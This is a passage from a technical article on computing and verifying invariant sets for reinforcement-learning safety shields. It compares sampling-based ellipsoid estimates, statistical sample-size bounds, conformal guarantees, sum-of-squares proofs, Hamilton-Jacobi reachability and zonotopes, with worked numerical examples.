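| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | passes |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | passes |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | passes |
| 8 | 2.83 | 2.39 | passes |
| 16 | 4 | 3.8 | passes |
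| 32 | 5.66 | 5.79 | fails |

The algorithm returns |x| ≤ 4, although the true limit is 5. It never tries a size between 16 and 32.

In this example, the gap is a fifth of the length. In n dimensions, doubling c lengthens each axis by a factor of √2 and multiplies the volume by 2^(n/2). The largest invariant level set may have a c almost twice the last value that passed, so in two dimensions the algorithm can miss nearly half the volume. In eleven dimensions, doubling c multiplies the volume by 2^5.5, or about 45, so the returned ellipsoid may have little more than 2% of the largest one's volume.

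A few more tests can close most of this gap. Tedrake, who tests each level with a mathematical proof, searches for the largest level that passes, and the same search works with rollouts. In the scalar system, the first test between 16 and 32 uses their geometric mean, 22.6, which passes and gives |x| ≤ 4.76. The second, at 26.9, fails. The third, at 24.7, passes and gives |x| ≤ 4.97. In eleven dimensions, four such tests reduce the possible shortfall in volume from a factor of 45 to about 1.3.

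### Larger sets can pass after a smaller one fails

Stopping at the first failure makes sense if every larger level set would fail too, but this is not always so. Tedrake adds an unknown constant push α to the earlier example:

dx/dt = −x + x³ + α, with |α| < 1/4

The level set V ≤ 1/32, or |x| ≤ 0.25, is not invariant for every such α, because near zero the pull back to the equilibrium is too weak to counter the push. Further out the pull is stronger, and the set V ≤ 1/3, or |x| ≤ 0.82, is invariant whatever the push. A growing algorithm that started at V = 1/32 would stop immediately and return nothing, even though the next size, 1/16, would have passed the invariance check.

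The scalar system behaves the same way when |w| ≤ 0.5. Under the controller u = −0.7x with the limit on u, an interval |x| ≤ r is robustly invariant only for r between 1 and 2.5. The algorithm would fail immediately if it started from r = 0.5, although the intervals with r = 1, 1.41 and 2 would all pass.

When there is a disturbance, the algorithm should start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain the scatter the disturbance causes, or try several larger sizes after a failure. A shield needs only one invariant set, so it can use a larger ellipsoid that passes even if smaller ones failed.

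### Starting large and shrinking

Robotics researchers often plan a trajectory to a goal, add feedback that corrects small deviations, and then look for the surrounding states from which this controller still reaches the goal. They call this region a funnel because the controller brings many starting states into a small set at the end.

The algorithm in *Feedback-Motion-Planning with Simulation-Based LQR-Trees* (Reist, Preiswerk and Tedrake, 2016) starts with a funnel of unlimited size and only ever shrinks it. It draws a random state inside the current funnel and simulates the controller from there. If the run reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, the funnel stays the same. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the funnel just enough to exclude the starting state. It also checks the later states of the failed run against the later cross-sections of the funnel and trims those cross-sections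 too.

Reist and colleagues describe the cross-sections as balls under some measure of distance. Shala and colleagues use ellipsoids whose shape comes from the LQR cost. For a fixed equilibrium, they describe a simpler version that needs no full simulation. It draws a state x from E(c), checks whether V decreases there, and lowers c to V(x) if it doesn't.

For the scalar system without disturbance, this version can start from the whole safe set, |x| ≤ 10. A sampled state fails, and shortens the interval, exactly when |x| > 5. With uniform sampling, each failure on average halves the distance from the interval's edge to 5, so five failures bring the edge to about 5.16. Progress then slows because failures become rare. At |x| ≤ 5.1, only about one sample in 51 fails.

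Shala and colleagues saw the same slowdown when they simulated a satellite using a robot arm to stop captured debris from tumbling, a system with eighteen state coordinates. As the funnel shrinks, most of the sampled states succeed, and a successful simulation leaves the estimate unchanged. They ran the estimation five times for each of three fuel limits, with 1,000 simulations each time, and obtained similar but not identical funnels from different random seeds. In *Towards Planning and Control of Hybrid Systems with Limit Cycle*, Natarajan, Rajasekaran and Taylor (2017) also list the huge number of samples as a drawback of the method.

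Like the inward procedure, a shrinking estimate normally approaches the true set from outside, so a shield that relied on it could accept states that are bound to fail. Reist and colleagues instead use their funnels to choose which of many controllers to apply from a given state. They acknowledge that simulation lacks the guarantees of formal verification. However, the method works for almost any system that a computer can simulate, including one with constraints that are hard to write as equations.

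The simpler version has another weakness when there is a disturbance. In the scalar system with |w| ≤ 0.5, V can rise from any state with |x| < 1, since the disturbance can outweigh the controller's correction. If the check allows for the worst disturbance, a sample from this region fails and the algorithm cuts the interval back to that sample. Repeated failures shrink the interval towards zero, even though |x| ≤ 2.5 is invariant. The growing algorithm avoids this error by testing whether a run stays inside the whole level set.

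### What the ellipsoidal shape leaves out

An ellipsoid is convenient because it takes little memory to store and little computation to check. In eleven dimensions, the symmetric matrix P has 66 independent entries, and one short calculation tests whether a state is in the set. But in his slides *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake calls funnels of this kind "Conservative in almost every way", and part of the reason is geometric.

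For two independent copies of the scalar system, each with its own action, the maximal control invariant set is the square |x₁| ≤ 5, |x₂| ≤ 5. The largest ellipse inside it is a circle of radius 5, which covers 79% of the area. With eleven copies, the largest ellipsoid is a ball that covers only 0.09% of the cube's volume. The ball still reaches the true limit along every axis, but it leaves out the corners, where several coordinates are far from zero at once. In high dimensions, most of a cube's volume is near its corners.

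A poor choice of P loses more of the maximal set. Suppose the second copy has a weaker actuator, with |u₂| ≤ 0.1, so its limit is |x₂| ≤ 0.5. The maximal set is now a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide. If P is the identity matrix, the level sets are circles, and growth has to stop at a radius of 0.5, the limit on the second coordinate, even though the first could reach 5. The circle covers 8% of the rectangle. Giving the second coordinate a weight of 100 in P turns the circles into ellipses with the same proportions as the rectangle, and the coverage returns to 79%.

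Engineers can therefore increase the volume by searching over ellipsoid shapes as well as sizes. Girlanda and colleagues use an optimiser to vary the LQR cost matrices, which determine both the controller and the ellipsoids, and score each choice by the volume of the resulting funnel. In a second layer, they also vary the machine's design. They applied the method to a pendulum with a weak motor and to a pole on a cart.

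Converting the ellipsoid into another shape can lose volume again. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield uses sets with flat sides, so they replaced the final ellipsoid with an inscribed box and its convex hull. A box inside an eleven-dimensional ellipsoid can hold at most about 0.2% of the ellipsoid's volume. The box may also not be invariant, because a subset of an invariant set need not be invariant. If the ellipsoid was invariant under the backup policy and inside the safe set, a system that starts in the box still remains safe, because the policy keeps it in the ellipsoid.

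### Combining several ellipsoids

The simplest way to cover more of the safe set is to use several ellipsoids. A union of control invariant sets is control invariant, so an engineer can grow an ellipsoid around each of several equilibria, or grow ellipsoids of different shapes around the same equilibrium, and use their union. The shield then has to store which controller belongs to which ellipsoid.

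For linear systems, the safe set can also include the space between the ellipsoids. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares, 2025) uses the convex hull of several ellipsoids, which contains every weighted average of their states. At such an average, the controller can apply the same weighted average of the corresponding actions. Because the system is linear, the next state is then the same average of the states that would have followed from the original ones, so it also lies in the hull. The resulting controller has different linear rules in different regions. Esmaeili and colleagues chose this design because a single linear controller limits the size of the safe region, and therefore where the learned policy can operate. They assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so their guarantees hold on average or with a chosen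 probability.

The averaging argument fails for nonlinear systems and for safe sets with obstacles. A car may be able to pass an obstacle by steering left or right, but the average of the two commands takes it straight into the obstacle.

Funnels extend the idea to states far from any equilibrium. *Robust Entry Vehicle Guidance with Sampling-Based Invariant Funnels* (Derollez, Le Cleac'h and Manchester, 2020) builds one for a spacecraft entering the atmosphere of Mars. At each time step, the funnel's cross-section is an ellipsoid with its own fixed matrix P, and the calculation determines only the ellipsoid's size. If each cross-section leads into the next and the last lies inside a control invariant set, then the union of the cross-sections and that set is control invariant.

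*LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues, 2009) combines many such funnels into a tree that gradually covers the states from which the goal is reachable. The simulation-based version by Reist and colleagues draws random states. Whenever no existing funnel contains the drawn state, it plans a new trajectory from that state and adds a funnel around the trajectory. Natarajan and colleagues adapted LQR trees to a simple walking robot, with funnels that lead from disturbed states back to a repeating gait rather than to an equilibrium.

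When several funnels contain a sampled state, the algorithm of Reist and colleagues first tries the controller whose reference state is nearest, and stops testing that state as soon as one controller succeeds. The other funnels may therefore contain untested states that their own controllers cannot handle. Testing every controller at every sample would prevent this, but in a trial on a pendulum it took about seven times as long and added about 50% more reference states to the tree. Without the extra tests, the evidence applies only to the whole tree together with its rule for choosing a controller, so a shield cannot rely on a single funnel taken from the tree.

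## What Monte Carlo rollouts can show about invariance

The growing algorithm accepts an ellipsoid if none of its rollouts leaves it. A single rollout that leaves proves that the ellipsoid is not invariant for the simulated system under that controller. If all the rollouts stay inside, untested states could still lead out of the ellipsoid, so the evidence is only statistical and depends on how many rollouts there were, where they started and how long they lasted.

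### The sample-size formula

Suppose a program draws K starting states independently from some distribution over the set, for example the uniform one. Let p be the probability that a run from such a state leaves the set. All K runs then stay inside with probability (1 − p)^K. If p is ε or more, this probability is at most (1 − ε)^K, so a misleading clean result has a probability of at most δ when

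(1 − ε)^K ≤ δ

Solving for K gives

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For small ε, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) derives the formula for a shield that simulates random disturbances at every step, but the same reasoning applies to random starting states.

The table gives the upper limit on the failing share of starting states after K runs without a failure.

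| Rollouts, K | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 46,050 | 0.0065% | 0.01% |
| 460,515 | 0.00065% | 0.001% |

The 256 rollouts used for the hopping robot therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that less than about 1.2% of the ellipsoid's volume leads out of it, if the starting states were sampled uniformly. If 1.2% of the states did fail, at most one such test in twenty would find no failures. This does not mean that the ellipsoid has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, which would also depend on how plausible that was before the test.

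The number of rollouts this formula requires is much more sensitive to ε than to the confidence level. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes 1,181 rollouts instead of 256, but cutting ε to a tenth multiplies the number of rollouts by ten.

Goodall and Belardinelli use the formula to argue that sampling is too slow for their shield. They give about 46,000 samples for ε = 10⁻⁵ and δ = 0.01, but that is the number for ε = 10⁻⁴, and 10⁻⁵ would need about 460,000. Their reported safety bounds, 0.98 for a pole on a cart over 200 steps and 0.90 for the hopping robot over 1,000 steps, also match a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per step. At 10⁻⁵ the bounds would be 0.998 and 0.99.

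### From a share of states to an invariant set

Invariance must hold from every state in the set, but no finite number of runs K reduces ε to zero. If there were no disturbance and runs could last forever, the states from which a run never leaves the ellipsoid would form an invariant set, because if the run from x stays inside, so does the run from the state after x. In that case, 256 runs that never left the ellipsoid would give 95% confidence that it contains an invariant set with at least 98.8% of its volume.

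The rollouts don't show where the remaining 1.2% is. A shield that treats the whole ellipsoid as verified will also accept those states. How much this matters depends on how often the system visits them, and a learned policy does not visit states uniformly. If a robot earns more reward by leaning forward, it may spend most of its time in a part of the ellipsoid that contains few of the samples.

In high dimensions, a wide region where control fails can take up very little of the set's volume. Suppose control fails wherever one coordinate passes 80% of the radius in one direction. In a disc, this region has 5% of the area, and the chance that 256 uniform samples all miss it is about one in a million. In an eleven-dimensional ball, it has 0.03% of the volume, and 256 samples all miss it about 93% of the time. A 99% chance of hitting it would take about 15,600 samples. The volume shares are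 the same for ellipsoids, since stretching a ball changes all volumes by the same factor. The region is no harder to enter in eleven dimensions than in the disc, because a state starting at the centre still has to cover 80% of the radius in the same direction.

Shala and colleagues suggest drawing more of the samples from the outer part of the ellipsoid, where failures are more likely. This has a limited effect because, in eleven dimensions, uniform sampling already puts 91% of the states in the outermost fifth of the radius. If all the samples lay on the surface, the share in the failing region would rise only to 0.09%, and 256 samples would still miss it about 80% of the time because there are too many directions to cover.

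The box that Goodall and Belardinelli cut from their final ellipsoid has a similar problem. It can hold at most about 0.2% of the ellipsoid's volume, so if the 256 starting states in the last test were sampled uniformly, there was at least a 59% chance that none of them lay inside the box. A limit of 1.2% on the failing volume does not rule out that the whole box fails. That is unlikely, because a linear controller works best near the equilibrium, but this reason comes from the linearisation, not the rollouts.

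### When to stop a run

In the scalar system, a run from x = 5.05 will leave the safe set |x| ≤ 10 even under the strongest correction. Its excess over 5 starts at 0.05 and grows by a fifth per step, so it takes 26 steps to leave. A 20-step test that checks only whether the state is still safe will pass this run, although x has reached 6.9 and is still rising.

Like 20 rounds of the inward procedure, that test passes every state with |x| ≤ 5.13. This interval would pass even with a million rollouts, although 2.5% of its states are bound to fail eventually. Only longer rollouts reduce this error. With 50 steps, the limit falls to 5.0005.

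A stricter test is whether the run leaves the candidate set itself, which is what the growing algorithm checks. From 5.05 the next state is 5.06, so a run from the edge of |x| ≤ 5.05 fails at once. But a strict check on short runs can also mislead. Suppose a system without actions follows x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.01, and the candidate set is the interval from 0 to 1. Only the states below 0.01, which make up 1% of the interval, leave it in one step, so 256 one-step runs from random starting states all pass about 8% of the time. Every state leaves within 101 steps, so a single run of that length would show that the set is not invariant.

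Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, call a set ε almost-invariant if the states that leave it in one step have probability at most ε. By this definition, the interval from 0 to 1 can be 1% almost-invariant even if every trajectory that starts in it eventually leaves.

The method gives a stronger result than the definition requires. It draws K random states from the safe set, runs the system from each one under a fixed controller, and records the latest step at which any run leaves the safe set. The estimate consists of all states that stay safe for at least that many steps. If K satisfies the sample-size formula, then with confidence 1 − δ, less than a fraction ε of the estimate consists of states that eventually leave the safe set.

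In the scalar system, about half of 256 uniform samples would start with |x| > 5 and fail. The failing sample closest to this limit would typically start about 0.04 past it and fail after 27 steps. The estimate would then be |x| ≤ 5.04, which is slightly too large, as the theorem allows.

The theorem assumes that we can tell which runs never leave, but every simulation is finite. Wang and Jungers therefore stop a run and count it as safe once it has stayed inside for a long time and its state remains close to states it has already visited. This rule is sensible for a system that settles down, but a run that drifts very slowly could meet both conditions and still fail later.

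### Testing several sizes in turn

The growing algorithm tests one size after another. If it draws fresh samples for each test and stops at the first failure, the risks of a misleading pass do not add up across tests. A size is bad if a share ε or more of its states fail. For the algorithm to return any bad size, the smallest bad size it tries must pass its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

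This protection ends when the search continues after a failure. The refinement described above runs four extra tests between the last pass and the first failure. Each can add δ to the risk of a bad result, raising it from 5% to as much as 25%. Using 394 rollouts per test instead of 256 brings the risk back to 5%.

Unrecorded retries do more damage. Suppose 1.2% of an ellipsoid's states fail, and an engineer reruns the test with new random seeds until it passes. This will take about twenty attempts on average, and the final batch of runs will look just like one that passed without retries.

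### Disturbances and errors in the simulator

Goodall and Belardinelli left disturbances out of the hopping robot model because the system was already complex. In the scalar system with |w| ≤ 0.5, leaving out the disturbance would double the invariant set, from |x| ≤ 2.5 to |x| ≤ 5.

Adding random gusts to the simulation solves only part of the problem, because robust invariance has to hold for the worst sequence of gusts and a random rollout usually contains a typical one. From x = 3, for example, nine outward gusts in a row at full strength push the state past 5, where even the strongest correction can't bring it back without inward gusts. If each gust is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, only one run in 512 begins with that sequence. A single inward gust at the start takes the state to 2.1, inside the robust set, and the run stays safe. Simulating the worst gusts directly would reveal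 the failure here, but in a complicated system they may be hard to identify.

The simulator may also be wrong. If the true system multiplies the state by 1.25 at each step instead of 1.2, its maximal control invariant set is |x| ≤ 4. The coefficient is off by only 4%, but the true set is a fifth smaller than the simulator's. More rollouts from the same simulator cannot reveal this, because every simulated run still passes when it starts from a state outside the true set but inside the simulator's.

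Shala and colleagues tested their estimates on a small real robot with eight propellers that floats over a table on a cushion of air. They released it from 23 starting states inside the estimated funnel. It always came close to the planned path, but some runs ended outside the goal region because the robot was still moving too fast, and most of these had started near the funnel's edge. The simulation left out several parts of the set-up, including the propellers' delay and their failure to respond to small commands.

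### Sampled sets in published shields

Shields have relied on sampled sets for some years. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate long runs under a stabilising controller and fit a box around the visited states. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the box is invariant, but report that it works well in their experiments.

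Two years later, Bastani and colleagues, who included both of these authors, correctly criticised the technique as a heuristic that does not guarantee safety. They replaced it with a calculated bound on the linearisation error, which depends on how quickly the dynamics and their derivatives can change. The systems that were hardest to analyse were two walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, half-cheetah and ant. They had no equations from which to calculate the bound for these two, so they went back to the sampling heuristic.

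Li and Bastani prove a statistical bound for another part of their method, the boxes that predict where the system will be at each step of a recovery. The bound requires many samples because the method uses the same runs to construct and test each box, so the bound has to cover every box that those runs might have produced. The number of samples grows roughly as n/ε², where n is the number of state coordinates. For one box in four dimensions with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 17,900 samples, compared with 59 for testing a set fixed in advance.

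Bastani and colleagues, who check recovery runs directly, estimate that this reduced the time per control step for a pole on a cart from 57 seconds to 0.39 seconds. Anyone who fits a set to simulated data can also get the bound that needs less computation by fitting the set to one batch of runs and testing it on a fresh batch.

### Scenario and conformal guarantees

*Probabilistic stabilizability certificates for a class of black-box linear systems* (Wang and Jungers, 2021) applies the scenario approach to control invariance, without fixing the action in advance. The scenario approach treats random samples as constraints on an optimisation problem and bounds the probability that the solution would violate the constraint from a new sample. Given a set with flat sides, the method uses sampled data to look for a suitable action at each corner. Checking the corners is enough for a linear system,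 by the averaging argument used earlier for convex hulls. If a linear program finds a solution, the paper gives a probabilistic bound on whether the set is control invariant for the true system.

Conformal prediction gives each run a score, which for an ellipsoid could be the highest value that V reaches during the run. If 256 calibration runs and one new run are independent and come from the same distribution, each of the 257 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore scores higher than all the calibration runs with probability at most 1/257, or 0.39%. The ellipsoid where V is at most the highest calibration score thus contains the entire new run with probability at least 99.6%, whatever the dynamics.

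This figure seems better than the 1.2% from the sample-size formula only because it is an average over lucky and unlucky calibration batches. A user has only one batch and may want a limit that holds for 95% of batches, and that limit is again 1.2%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that this agreement between the two methods is general. If conformal prediction uses the stricter, batch-by-batch form of its guarantee and the scenario approach is allowed to discard some samples, they produce identical estimates of a reachable set with identical bounds. Only the interpretation differs, since the conformal guarantee is about the next observation and the scenario guarantee is about the error of the set already computed.

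Both methods can tolerate a few failed runs. One failure in 256 raises the upper limit on the failing share from 1.2% to about 1.8%, but that same failure would disprove strict invariance.

These guarantees all require the runs to be independent, or to meet the slightly weaker condition that their order carries no information. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check whole trajectories of a neural-network controller, and meets this requirement by generating every run independently. Runs collected during reinforcement learning usually violate it, because the policy changes between them.

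*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) addresses the mismatch between sampled and visited states. The method first uses conformal prediction to decide when a learned safety controller should take over from the normal one. It then runs the combined system and calibrates a second guarantee on the resulting trajectories. These samples come from states the system visits, but the guarantee holds only for that combination of controllers. Retraining the normal controller changes the distribution, so the calibration must be repeated, whereas a proof that a set is invariant under the backup policy would still hold.

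A third use of conformal prediction addresses errors in the model. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) put statistical intervals around the predicted next state of an unknown system. They compute every state the system could reach within those intervals and check that all are safe. Their guarantee covers a limited number of future steps, and they train policies to maximize that number while still earning reward.

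### Cost, and the case for sampling

Goodall and Belardinelli timed sampling inside a shield, where it must finish before the machine can act. Their shield learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions include uncertainty estimates, and predicts several steps ahead under the backup policy. They compared two ways to estimate the spread of future states, an approximate formula and random sampling from the model. The table shows how many seconds each method took to choose one action for a pole on a cart, with a model trained on 1,000 observations.

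| Steps predicted | Formula | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 36 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 15 | 116 |

Even 5,000 samples give a limit of only about 0.1% at 99% confidence. In a second comparison, with 5,000 observations and 100 predicted steps, the formula took 10 seconds and 5,000 samples took 800. But five samples took 265 seconds and 1,000 took 334, so much of the time was a fixed overhead for sampling from this kind of model. An ordinary simulator would not have that overhead.

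The times also matter much less for testing a set, because the test happens once, before the machine runs, and the rollouts can run in parallel. Going from 256 rollouts to 46,050 multiplies the work by 180, which may be reasonable for a limit of 0.01%.

The best argument for sampling is that it needs only a simulator, whereas Shala and colleagues point out that a common method of proof works only for polynomials. The required sample size also does not depend on the number of state coordinates. If none of 256 uniform rollouts fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2% whether the state has two coordinates or two hundred, although each rollout may take longer to simulate with more coordinates.

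Li and Bastani add that random disturbances already create some chance of failure, so a small extra chance from sampling does not change the kind of guarantee. This argument is reasonable for systems with unbounded noise, where strict invariance is unattainable anyway. It is less convincing when the disturbance is bounded and a proof might rule out failure altogether.

The independence from dimension also has a price, which Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, work out. They study how well random runs can reveal the set of states that a system reaches after a time T. A limit on the missed probability, they note, allows an estimate to miss a thin region that lies far from everything else. They therefore require accuracy in distance, so that every reachable state lies within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate lies within r of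 a reachable one. For any method based on independent samples, they prove that some system in the class they study needs at least

e^{nLT} (R/r)^n ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

samples. Here R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states, and L limits how quickly nearby states can move apart.

If the dynamics hardly stretch distances, the first factor is close to 1. With r at 8% of R and δ at 1%, the formula then gives about 76 samples in two dimensions and 1.1 billion in eleven. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues also used an algorithm to choose starting states that would enlarge the estimate as much as possible. The algorithm needed fewer samples than uniform sampling, but the number still grew with the dimension in the same way.

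## Proofs of invariance and what they cost

A proof of invariance needs to check only one step from every state in the set, whereas a proof that follows the system forward in time must cover every step. Bastani and colleagues timed a proof of the second kind on a controller for the pole on a cart. Covering 25 steps took about 24 minutes, and the time grew about a hundredfold between 10 and 20 steps. They extrapolate that 200 steps would take more than 10³⁰ years.

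The hard part of a one-step proof is bounding where a whole set of states can go when the dynamics are nonlinear. The bound may overestimate the set of next states, but it must not miss any. If it overestimates too much, the proof fails even if the set is invariant, and the engineer has to use a smaller set. Tighter bounds take more computation or more knowledge of the dynamics.

### Bounding the linearisation error

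Bastani and colleagues use one of the simplest bounds. Their set is a ball of radius r around an equilibrium, under an LQR controller. Let z be the deviation from the equilibrium and M = A − BK, as before. The next deviation is Mz + e, where e contains the disturbance and everything that the linearisation leaves out. Suppose that M shortens every vector to at most α times its length, with α < 1. Then the ball is invariant if

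αr + ‖e‖ ≤ r

for every state in the ball and every disturbance.

Taylor's theorem supplies a limit on e. The assumptions are that f and its first derivatives are Lipschitz with constant L, which means that they change by at most L times the distance moved, and that no disturbance is larger than w_max. For n state coordinates, the lemma gives

‖e‖ ≤ L·w_max + ½ L(1 + ‖K‖) n^(3/2) r²

The first term is the effect of the disturbance and the second is the effect of curvature. The factor n^(3/2) is large because the proof allows for every second derivative of every coordinate reaching its bound at the same time.

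Without disturbance, the condition for invariance becomes

r ≤ 2(1 − α) / ( L(1 + ‖K‖) n^(3/2) )

For α = 0.9, L = 1 and ‖K‖ = 1, the bound is r ≤ 0.1/n^(3/2). The largest radius is 0.035 for two coordinates, 0.0125 for four and 0.0027 for eleven. These constants are illustrative, but the dependence on n does not come from them. For comparison, the safe set in the cart-pole experiment lets the pole lean by 0.15 radians, twelve times the radius for four coordinates.

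A disturbance adds a lower limit on r. With four coordinates and the same constants, the condition is

8r² − 0.1r + w_max ≤ 0

For w_max = 0.0002, it holds for radii from 0.0025 to 0.01. A smaller ball fails because the disturbance can push the state straight out of it, and a larger one fails because of the curvature. The range of workable radii narrows as w_max grows, and above about 0.0003 no radius works. With eleven coordinates, this threshold is about 0.00007. An invariant set may still exist above the threshold, but this bound can't be used to prove it.

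Two formulas in the paper need correction before the method is implemented. According to the text, the radius is the largest r that satisfies the inequality, but the displayed formula maximises the bound on ‖e‖ divided by 1 − α. With the four-coordinate constants and a safe ball of radius 1, that formula gives a radius of 80. The curvature term in the lemma is also too small for controllers with high gain. With one coordinate, if f contains the term Lu²/2, the controller u = −Kx turns it into LK²x²/2. The lemma's error bound is only L(1 + K)x²/2, which is smaller once K exceeds about 1.6. Squaring the factor 1 + ‖K‖ corrects this and halves the radii above.

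The condition on α depends on the choice of coordinates. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.6) is stable, because its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.6, but it sends the point (0, 1) to (2, 0.6), more than twice as far from the origin. No ball is invariant under it. As Bastani and colleagues note, changing to the coordinates of the eigenvectors solves this. A ball in those coordinates is an ellipsoid in the original ones, so the change of coordinates supplies an ellipsoid, as the Lyapunov equation did earlier. The constant L must be recomputed in the new coordinates.

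The method takes almost no computing time, and it extends to a partly unknown model. If a Gaussian process describes the unknown part and its size stays below θ_max with high probability, the method adds θ_max to w_max, and the small chance that the unknown part exceeds θ_max adds to the chance of an accident. But the larger disturbance term narrows the range of radii or leaves none.

### Sum-of-squares programs

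The Lipschitz constant reduces the dynamics to a single number. Sum-of-squares programs use the equations themselves, provided that they are polynomials. To show that a polynomial is never negative, it is enough to write it as a sum of squares, as in

x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²

A computer can search for such a decomposition with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix.

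Invariance requires this only inside a level set V ≤ c, and a second polynomial, the multiplier λ, restricts the claim to that region. If λ and

−dV/dt + λ(V − c)

are both sums of squares, V cannot increase anywhere in the level set. There V − c is at most zero, so the second term is too, and −dV/dt has to be at least zero for the sum to be nonnegative.

Tedrake's earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, needs only one line. The choice λ = 2x² gives

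x² − x⁴ + 2x²(x²/2 − c) = (1 − 2c)x²

This is a square whenever c ≤ 1/2, which means |x| ≤ 1. The proof therefore reaches the true limit.

In general both λ and c are unknown, and their product makes the problem nonconvex. Girlanda and colleagues describe the usual approach, which alternates between two convex problems. The first fixes c and finds the multiplier λ that satisfies the condition with the most slack, and the second fixes λ and increases c. This approach needs a reasonable starting value for c. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* addresses the nonconvex problem directly.

 

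This 2026 paper gives an algorithm that searches for V and a polynomial controller together, under limits on both states and actions. One of its examples, the pitching motion of an aircraft, has four state coordinates and two control inputs, and the alternating method cannot solve it directly.

The computation required depends mainly on the number of coordinates and the degree of the polynomials, as *Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints* (2025) explains. In discrete time, a quadratic V and cubic dynamics produce a polynomial of degree six. The unknown matrix then has 35 rows for four coordinates, 364 for eleven and 1,771 for twenty. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) uses these programs to enlarge the invariant set behind a backup controller with limited actions. It leaves larger systems to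 future work, which would search only for a special kind of sum of squares that a computer can find faster. The proofs would be just as valid, but the restricted search could miss sets that the full search would find.

Many machines have non-polynomial dynamics because any rotating joint introduces sines and cosines. Engineers often replace these with Taylor polynomials, but a proof for the approximate model applies to the original only if it also allows for the approximation error. *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) instead encloses each non-polynomial term between polynomials. In two examples, this tighter enclosure gave regions of attraction 3.38 to 16 times larger than those from the older technique, which encloses each term between two straight lines.

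Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield from a polynomial proof of this kind. They trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, then searched for a linear controller that imitates it and found −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity. A solver then looked for a polynomial E that is positive on all unsafe states, at most zero on all starting states, and never increases in a step under the linear controller. With such a polynomial, every state the controller can reach from the start has E ≤ 0 and is therefore safe. If the solver finds none, counterexamples guide the search for another controller. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's non-polynomial terms with Taylor expansions, so the caveat about approximate models applies here too.

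### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and grids

The methods described so far fix a controller or a family of controllers, then search for a set that it can keep the system inside. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is instead used to compute the maximal control invariant set, with no restriction on its shape.

It starts from a margin h(x) that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, such as 10 − |x| in the scalar system. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. States with a nonnegative value make up the maximal robust control invariant set. In discrete time, the calculation repeats

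V_{k+1}(x) = min( h(x), max_u min_w V_k(f(x, u, w)) )

with V₀ = h. In the scalar system without disturbance, the state x = 9.5 has a margin of 0.5. The strongest correction leads to 10.4, where the margin is −0.4, so the value of 9.5 drops to −0.4 after one round. This is the inward procedure with a number attached to each state. In continuous time, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

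Solving the equation numerically usually requires a grid over the state space. With 100 points per axis and eight bytes per point, the table takes 0.8 gigabytes for four coordinates and 8 terabytes for six. Values between grid points are approximate, and stopping the computation early leaves a set that is too large, so the result can't serve as a proof for a shield without bounds on these errors. *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems* (Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff) describes variants that replace the equation with inequalities and a semidefinite program. These avoid the grid, but an engineer has to design the controller beforehand.

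Other methods divide the state space into cells and bound where the system can go from each cell. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (Brown, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2023) refines the cells repeatedly to approximate the maximal set to within a guaranteed precision. The number of cells still limits such methods to systems with few coordinates.

Some systems have structure that reduces the work. In a monotone system, raising the starting state never lowers the later ones, so under suitable constraints a single threshold can separate the safe values of a coordinate from the unsafe ones. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this to store a control invariant set as a table of thresholds. The table does not include a control policy, so a shield would have to find the safe action another way.

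### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of points c + Gλ, where c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are called generators, and the entries of λ each range from −1 to 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators add pairs of parallel sides. Zonotopes suit reachability calculations because applying a linear map only requires multiplying c and G by a matrix, and adding two zonotopes only requires adding their centres and joining their lists of generators.

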